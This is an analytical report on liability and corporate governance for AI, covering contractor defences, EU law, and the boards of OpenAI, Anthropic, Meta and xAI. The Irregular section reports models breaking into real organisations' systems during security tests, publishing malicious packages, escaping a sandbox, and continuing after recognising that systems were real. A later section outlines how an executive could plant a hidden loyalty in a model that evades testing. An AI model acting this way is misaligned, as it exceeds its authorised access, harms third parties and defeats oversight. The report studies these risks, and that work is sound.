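The reasoning starts from a federal statute that lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but exempts policy choices that the law leaves to officials. The design of a military helicopter is such a choice, because it may involve trading some safety for combat effectiveness. If juries could make the manufacturer pay for that choice, the manufacturer would raise its prices and the government would still pay.

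The first two conditions ensure that an official, and not just the company, considered the feature. Without the third, the defence would give a supplier an incentive to stay silent, since a warning might lose it the contract.

Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that an official might give a design no more than "a rubber stamp", having missed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. He added that the defence would apply to claims by anyone the design injured, including children on a beach if the helicopter had crashed there. He thought only Congress could take away their right to compensation, and it had long resisted contractors' campaign for it to do so.

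### A lorry that no longer stops

To apply the test to AI, suppose that the US Army uses self-driving lorries to carry supplies between two bases in the United States. When the model cannot reliably identify what is on the road ahead, the lorry stops and waits for a remote operator. The Army finds that this delays its convoys too much and orders the developer in writing to remove the stop.

The developer warns that when it tested the lorry in thick fog without the stop, the lorry failed to brake for one cyclist in forty. An Army engineer reads the results, decides that the delays matter more, and confirms the order. The developer complies. A month later one of the lorries hits a cyclist on a foggy public road, and she sues the developer.

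She will probably lose, because the order described the feature precisely, an officer considered it, and the developer delivered what the Army had ordered and told the Army what it knew. State law may have required the developer to keep the stop, but the contract required the opposite, and the Court shields contractors in this kind of conflict.

If the cyclist sued the United States instead, the exemption for policy choices would probably defeat that claim too, because an officer weighed safety against speed. The defence can therefore leave neither the developer nor the client liable, so that she pays for her own injuries unless Congress chooses to compensate her. The Court had a good reason not to let juries overrule the Army's choice of design, but that reason does not justify leaving an injured bystander uncompensated.

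If the developer had the fog results but did not send them, the third condition fails and the developer loses the defence, unless the Army had learned of the danger some other way. The cyclist must still prove that the design was defective under state law.

But if the developer had never tested the lorry in fog, it would have known of no danger to report and would keep the defence. Because a company loses the defence by hiding a danger it knows about, the rule gives it some reason not to look for dangers. The Court considered a stricter test that would have avoided this. A contractor that did much of the design work would have had the defence only if it had warned of the design's risks and of the alternatives it knew about, and the government had clearly told it to go ahead. The majority rejected this test because it would discourage contractors from helping with design. For AI, where the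 developer does most of the design and testing, the stricter test looks better. A client can get part of the test's benefit by specifying in the contract which tests the developer must run.

**An off-the-shelf model.** Suppose instead that the Army orders standard lorries from a catalogue, and that model has never had a stop. In the Court's nearly identical example, an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards. The government has no significant interest in that feature because no official chose it. The cyclist's case can therefore go ahead, even if the developer sent a warning with the lorries.

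Much of the AI that governments buy is a standard product, like the catalogue lorry, rather than one built to a design the government approved, like Boyle's helicopter. An "all lawful uses" clause would probably not change this, because it permits uses without specifying any part of the design. A developer that accepts the clause and supplies its standard model should not assume that the government's permission will protect it in court.

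In April 2026 the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* that the defence is narrow. Fluor, a military contractor, employed Afghans at a US base in Afghanistan under a programme the military required. One of them was a Taliban operative, whom the military had vetted and approved despite knowing of his past involvement with the group. In 2016 he built a bomb on the base, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for failing to supervise its employee.

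The Court let the suit continue by six votes to three. The government had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave this man unsupervised, and the Army's investigation found that Fluor had failed to follow its instructions. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that state courts should not judge security arrangements in a war zone, because these are closely tied to military decisions such as bringing Afghans onto the base.

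His concern is reasonable, since the military and the contractor both contributed to the attack. But the majority's approach is useful when several parties contribute to a harm, because it focuses on who made the particular decision that the injured person complains about. If the developer of the lorries had accidentally slowed the brakes while removing the stop, the cyclist could sue over the brakes even though the Army had ordered the stop removed.

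Fluor provided a service, whereas Boyle's case was about equipment. A developer that runs a model for the government on its own computers arguably provides some of both. Which rule applies may not change the result much, because the older rule for services also protects a contractor only when it is sued for doing what the government validly authorised.

### Who counts as the maker in Europe

In the European Union, the AI Act determines who must make a system safe and answer to regulators for it, and the new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate an injured person.

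Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. These duties, which do not apply yet, include managing risks, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible. They will cover AI used as a safety component in running an electricity supply.

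If the grid agency's own staff retrained the model to work without the 5,000-home limit, the agency would probably become its provider. The developer would no longer be the provider of the modified version, but it would still have to cooperate and give the agency the information and technical access it needed. If the developer's engineers made the same change on the agency's orders, the developer would most likely remain the provider. Article 25 depends on who makes a modification, so a client can direct the design of a system without taking on the provider's duties.

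A developer does not have to hand over this information if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A usage policy that forbids unsupervised control of critical infrastructure might be enough. A client that ignored the policy and connected a general-purpose model to the power grid would then have all of a provider's duties and no right to the developer's help. This is fair to the developer but does little to protect the people who depend on the grid.

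The Act does not cover systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry could therefore have a safeguard removed from a targeting model without anyone acquiring duties under Article 25. The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than the buyer, so the Act would apply if a police force later used the same model for ordinary law enforcement.

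The Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose the developer warns the agency about the storm simulations but removes the grid limit at its request, and a blackout then stops a patient's home ventilator. A warning protected the developer in the American lorry case, but it probably would not under the directive. A manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but a customer's request is not a legal requirement, and the patient never saw the warning.

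The result may change if somebody else assembles or alters the system:

- If the prime contractor builds the model into a larger control system, the developer is only the maker of a component. It is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger system or from the contractor's instructions.
- If the agency substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and puts it into service, the agency counts as a manufacturer. The developer can argue that the defect did not exist in the version it supplied.
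- If both are liable, the patient's family can claim the full amount from either. The two can share the cost between themselves by contract, but no contract can remove their liability to the family.

The family would also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the engineer's confidential simulations, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely.

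The directive is less useful against surveillance. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not an invasion of privacy alone. A person whose movements an agency wrongly tracked would need to rely on other laws.

### When AI companies hired the contractor

In 2026 three AI developers found themselves in the client's position. They had used Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, to find out how well their models could break into computers. In these tests, called *capture-the-flag* exercises, a model looks for secret data hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario.

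Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment gave Claude access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found that three models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

The worst case involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company, got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after working out that the system was probably real. In two runs, it wrongly concluded that somebody had included the company in the test on purpose.

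Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package under a name it had found in the fictional company's instructions to new employees. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's network. Hamit (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the system was real.

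Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in Irregular's environments too. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes OpenAI's explanation, a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular. In OpenAI's better-known July incident, by contrast, its models exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape a test and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular played the matter down, saying in a statement reported by Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open. According to ComplexDiscovery, a spokesperson for the company attributed Meta's incident to the same problem as Anthropic's.

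Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. That puts the cause mainly in the network, which Irregular ran, but Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By August, Anthropic no longer believed that the incidents were "operational issues alone", according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This later view attributes part of the cause to the models.

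The second description is more convincing. Irregular left the network open, but Anthropic controlled much of the rest. It wrote instructions that set no limit on where Claude could look. As is standard in such tests, it also supplied the models without the cyber safeguards in its released versions.

Anthropic says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Ignorance can excuse people under Dennis Thompson's approach, but Anthropic could quite easily have found out. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic halted its tests on 23 July after noticing suspicious transcripts, and had found all three incidents by the next day.

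There was no real responsibility gap here either. If a company tells a model to break into computers and the network turns out to be open, the obvious danger is a break-in at a real company. This is true even though nobody could have predicted that Mythos 5 would look for a phone number to register an account and publish its package.

Irregular, a small firm between three much larger clients and the public, was in some danger of becoming a crumple zone. It did make the mistake, and the clients were entitled to say so. They would be using it as a crumple zone only if they treated its mistake as a reason not to examine their own models. Anthropic has gone some way to avoid this by giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

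The organisations that Claude broke into had the least control over what happened, although they did control their own passwords, which were weak. Two did not notice the break-ins until Anthropic told them on 27 July, and Anthropic had still not reached the third when it published its findings. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* observed that this organisation might still not know, four months after the earliest incident. If so, it is in no position to claim compensation. Taking responsibility for "the fixes" also does not commit anyone to paying for the damage.

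Anthropic had relied on a supplier's system with a fault that Anthropic could not see. The Department of War said it feared the same problem with Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic responded by planning more rigorous checks on its partners' infrastructure, and clients of AI developers can reasonably ask for similar checks on those developers.

### Responsibility and control

Most of these rules and cases support the principle that responsibility should follow control. Whoever decides on a feature should answer for the harm it causes, as far as they knew of the danger or could have found out. The Army would answer for removing the lorry's stop, and the developer for the brakes and any test result it kept to itself. Irregular would answer for the open network, and Anthropic for what it told its models to do and for not checking sooner.

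The principle is harder to apply when one party controls how a system is used and another knows its dangers. A department that runs a model on its own classified network controls every use of it, but may not know that the model fails at dusk. It would be unfair to hold the department responsible for a danger that only the developer could have discovered. The developer controls that information, so it should answer for failing to pass it on. This is the sensible part of the third condition in Boyle's case, and it should extend to dangers that a competent developer would have looked for.

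Developers can also give up control deliberately. Anthropic did so with Claude Gov, whereas OpenAI said it would run its own filters. If responsibility depended only on who had control at the moment of harm, OpenAI would bear more responsibility than Anthropic because it had kept a means of preventing harm, and other developers would have a reason not to monitor how their systems are used. A developer should therefore also answer for the decision to hand over control. It may have a good reason, such as a government's need to keep secrets, but it should have to justify the decision.

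The same applies to a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. It cannot recall the model or stop a stranger from training away its refusals. The stranger is mainly responsible for what he then does with the model, but the developer chose to make this possible and could have tested beforehand how easy the refusals were to remove.

Individual engineers usually control much less than the companies that employ them. The second engineer on the grid project removed the limit himself, but his manager could have given the job to someone else. It would be wrong to blame him in place of the two organisations that made the decision. He is still responsible for doing the work properly and reporting any danger he finds, and if he knows the change is likely to kill people, his instructions do not completely excuse him.

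The principle is hardest to apply when the government compels the developer. If the government used the Defense Production Act to make a developer retrain a model, the developer would still do the technical work but could not refuse. Under the statute, nobody is liable for damages for actions that result from complying with an order issued under it. This immunity is fair to the developer to the extent that the order leaves it no choice, though the developer should still have to report the dangers it finds. But the immunity does not oblige the government to compensate anyone. A government that takes control of a design by compulsion should accept liability for the resulting injuries, and Congress would have to write that into the law.

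## Who controls the developer itself

At the company that built the grid model, an engineer wanted to keep the 5,000-home limit and her manager was willing to drop it, so the company's answer depended on who made the final decision. The same is true of large AI developers. When Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms and OpenAI accepted them, a few people at the top of each company decided for everyone who worked there. A developer that claims a right to refuse should be able to explain who exercises that right and who can overrule them.

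### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business that made ChatGPT. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to that business but could not choose any of the board's members. On 17 November 2023, four of the six board members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

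By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

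OpenAI's board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but it could not make the staff work for a new one, and the company could not do without Microsoft's computers. The board had also given employees little reason to take its side. A law firm that later reviewed the episode found that the directors had acted within their powers and that worries about the safety of OpenAI's products had not led to the chief executive's dismissal. A board that could point to a specific danger might keep more of its staff.

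### What two attorneys general required of OpenAI

Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, did not accept that. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan, under which the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The foundation's stake was about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion (KPBS, 2025).

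The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from a special class of shares and doesn't depend on the size of its stake.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
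- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one other foundation director must also sit only on the foundation's board.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

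The second condition is unusually strict, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance profit against other interests. But its strength depends on what counts as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had criticised the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI has never publicly defined the phrase. The group asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

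In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". That overlooks 2023, when the board tried and failed. Some later evidence against him comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two model delays and met no resistance. Delaying a model is much easier than dismissing a chief executive, because the staff keep their leader and the company can still release the model later.

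The committee's influence before release is less certain. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, employees had several chances to stop. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they had their own staff to oversee the company.

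When the group wrote in September, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them were supervising themselves. That month Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) does not mention the company's board, so he may be the second separate director that California required. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. It is encouraging that a committee member is willing to write that in public. The committee's role also gives dissenters someone to address. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them.

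### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the original design had five voting trustees, who choose their own successors.

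Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the board. The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but the directors it elects could, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. A separate share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. The seven co-founders decide by majority how to cast its votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four of them can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters. The company has five classes of share, and the public can buy only one, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

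Founder control makes it easier for a company to refuse profitable work. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. Investors with a majority of votes might have made Amodei accept the department's terms. But if the founders want to move quickly, the trust is the main body that could stop them.

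The trust may well lose such a fight. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, on terms nobody had published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders instead of threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did. The founders would still have to persuade them first.

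The trust had also been slow to use the power it had. It was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in October that one of the four had been empty since May. This left the trust without a majority. The other six directors could split three against three, and the chief executive would then have the casting vote.

Another concern is the expertise of the board's safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on the company's own staff to explain what its models might do.

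### Founders who control the votes at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta. His shares carry extra votes, so he holds about 60 per cent of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the company. He can therefore elect every director, and a director who tried to block a model he wanted could lose their seat at the next annual meeting. Shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at those meetings, and The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

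Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026. SpaceX's later stock market listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has a foundation or trust that could remove its founder. A single controlling owner can stop a dangerous project quickly and is clearly to blame if he does not, but this arrangement protects the public only if he wants to stop it.

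An owner can also influence a model without giving an order. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model had looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to match it. The company then changed the model's instructions.

### Whom a model should obey

A board decides what a company will do, but a model answers millions of requests that no director ever sees. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec therefore also rank whose instructions the model should follow. Anthropic published the current constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024. (The Model Spec calls business customers "developers", which this report does not.)

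| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trains the model | Sets the outer limits, and may pause or retrain Claude | Writes the top-level rules, and may add instructions that outrank those of customers |
| The business customer | May give Claude a persona, restrict it to certain topics and change many defaults, but may not turn it against its users | May direct the model within OpenAI's rules, and outranks the user |
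| The user | May adjust tone and some defaults, unless the business forbids it | May change whatever OpenAI and the business have left open |
| May the model refuse its own developer? | Yes, if the request is seriously unethical, but it should not resist being stopped or retrained | No message, even from OpenAI, can override the top-level rules, but the model has no general licence to act on its own morality |

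The constitution goes further in letting a model refuse its developer. It forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It argues that people who grab power have always needed many helpers, some of whom might refuse, and that an AI replacing those helpers should be able to refuse too. It also says Claude should stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone inside Anthropic is bypassing the company's official process.

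Even if Claude refuses an instruction from Anthropic, it should not prevent the company from training a new version that obeys. Anthropic has good reason to require this, because a model that resisted correction whenever it was confident would be dangerous if it were wrong. This means that a refusal can only delay a determined management. The delay is still useful, because retraining takes work and the people who do it may ask why the company wants the change.

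OpenAI's management can change what its models refuse by rewriting the top-level rules in the Model Spec. The California memorandum does not list a new Model Spec among the changes that need the foundation's approval. The safety committee could still treat such a change as a safety matter.

These documents also describe what a company hopes its training will achieve. A model cannot check whether the board approved an order, and it may misjudge what is legitimate. Outsiders can compare a released model with its published rules, but they cannot do this for a private version that only a few employees use.

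### How control over design could become control over a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power in an established democracy. Past plotters needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. During the August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

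They describe three ways in which this could happen. A head of state might replace officials and troops with AI systems loyal only to him. A few people in a company or government might keep the strongest capabilities, such as hacking and military planning, for themselves. Or the leaders of an AI company might build a model that is secretly loyal to them, which could work like this:

1. A company's models come to do most of its research, including the training of their successors.
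2. An executive uses a version without safeguards to train a hidden loyalty into the next model, and to hide it from the company's tests.
3. That model helps to train later ones and passes the loyalty on, so the executive needs no further human help.
4. The government buys these models for its armed forces and ministries, and they pass its security tests.
5. At a moment the executive chooses, the systems obey him. They do not have to defeat the whole army, only to seize a few important places and confuse everyone else for long enough.

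The argument weakens the case for settling disputes by putting either the government or the developer in charge, because the first route runs through the government and the third runs through the developer.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to write rules against such misuse and apply them to models used inside the company, even by its chief executive. They also recommend that outside experts audit models for hidden loyalties, and that developers share their strongest systems with several parties so that no single group has a monopoly. They say governments should set rules for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

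The military tests described earlier suggest that today's models are much too unreliable to run a coup. Rules to prevent one are still needed early, because governments usually take years to change how they buy weapons, and the plotters would try to block any rule that came late. Christiano reports that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though his own forecast ranges from several months to several years.

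Another objection is that rivals with models nearly as good would notice a plot and could help to resist it. This is a good answer to the fear that one group will monopolise the strongest systems, as long as no company gets far ahead. It is less reassuring about hidden loyalties, because a company could plant them in its models without leading its rivals, and tests may miss them, as Hubinger and colleagues' experiment showed. At present an executive would also need skilled employees to help or look away, and one of them might talk. That protection will weaken as models take over more of the research.

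The safeguards also create risks. Every extra party with access to a powerful system might misuse it or let someone steal it. A model trained to refuse illegitimate orders might also refuse a lawful one in an emergency, the kind of failure the Department of War said it feared. The case for outside audits and several suppliers is stronger, because both are useful even if nobody ever plans a coup.

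### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on advanced AI. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia, and says they promised to "self-police". According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing is voluntary, and no court can enforce the terms.

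The best argument for the accord is that it exists at all, since Congress had passed nothing comparable. It covers companies with very different owners, including the two whose founders face the weakest internal checks. A board committee gives employees and reporters a named group of people to question. An auditor could look for hidden loyalties or check whether executives use models without safeguards. OpenAI has already presented the outside evaluators it let in that November as fulfilling the accord, though Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks they have less access than Altman had promised.

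But a board committee is only as independent as the board, and at Meta, Zuckerberg would in effect choose the people meant to restrain him. The president also said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and his administration had spent the year trying to make one of the signatories drop its limits. An overseer he chose might press a company harder for refusing requests than for ignoring dangers.

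### Stronger boards

A board can act before the company releases a model, using confidential information that a regulator might wait months to see, and it doesn't depend on which government is in power. OpenAI's arrangement suggests that a stronger board would need directors who do not also run the business and a duty to put safety ahead of profit. It would also need its own technical staff and lawyers, and a right to hear about serious incidents within days. If it published its decisions, employees and the public could judge whether it had good reasons before they took sides.

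The weakness of relying on trustees or a foundation's board to control a developer is that nobody outside the company chose them. Anthropic's trustees elect one another, and OpenAI's foundation has no members who can vote its directors out. They may well be wiser than a chief executive, but the objection to unelected executives making public policy largely applies to them too. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are a partial answer, because voters elect them. They can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its promises, but only because they oversee it as a charity, so they can't do the same to Meta.

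A trust also can't work if the founder refuses to create one. Zuckerberg and Musk have no reason to give up their votes unless the law or their investors require it.

### Public ownership

If a few private owners should not control such a powerful technology, the public could own it. The United States did something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it, while private contractors and universities ran many of the sites. A publicly owned AI laboratory would not have to please investors and could delay a model for a year without going bankrupt. Elected officials would answer for its mistakes. For those who share Seth Lazar's objection to private power over public life, public ownership is the most direct remedy.

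Nationalizing a developer would be extremely expensive, because the U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. The Standard put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. Buying one company would also leave its competitors in private hands. The government could instead build its own laboratory, which would give it a supplier that could not refuse, but the laboratory would have to compete with private companies for the same few researchers.

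A cheaper version is a *golden share*, which carries a veto over certain decisions but little or no ownership. The US government took one in US Steel in 2025, with powers over decisions such as closing plants. A golden share in an AI developer might let a public body veto the release of a model or the removal of a safeguard. Who held the share would matter a great deal, because a president could use it to demand a model without limits. An independent commission answerable to Congress would be harder for one person to control.

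Full ownership removes the separation that has made most of these disputes possible. The Department of War had to ask Anthropic to drop its limits, and Anthropic's refusal became public. If the government had owned the company, an official could have given the order in private, and the first of the three routes to a coup would have been shorter. On a smaller scale, if the electricity agency owned the developer, it could remove the 5,000-home limit without asking anyone outside. The engineer with the storm results would work for the organisation that wanted the change, and the hospital would need a separate regulator to hear her concerns.
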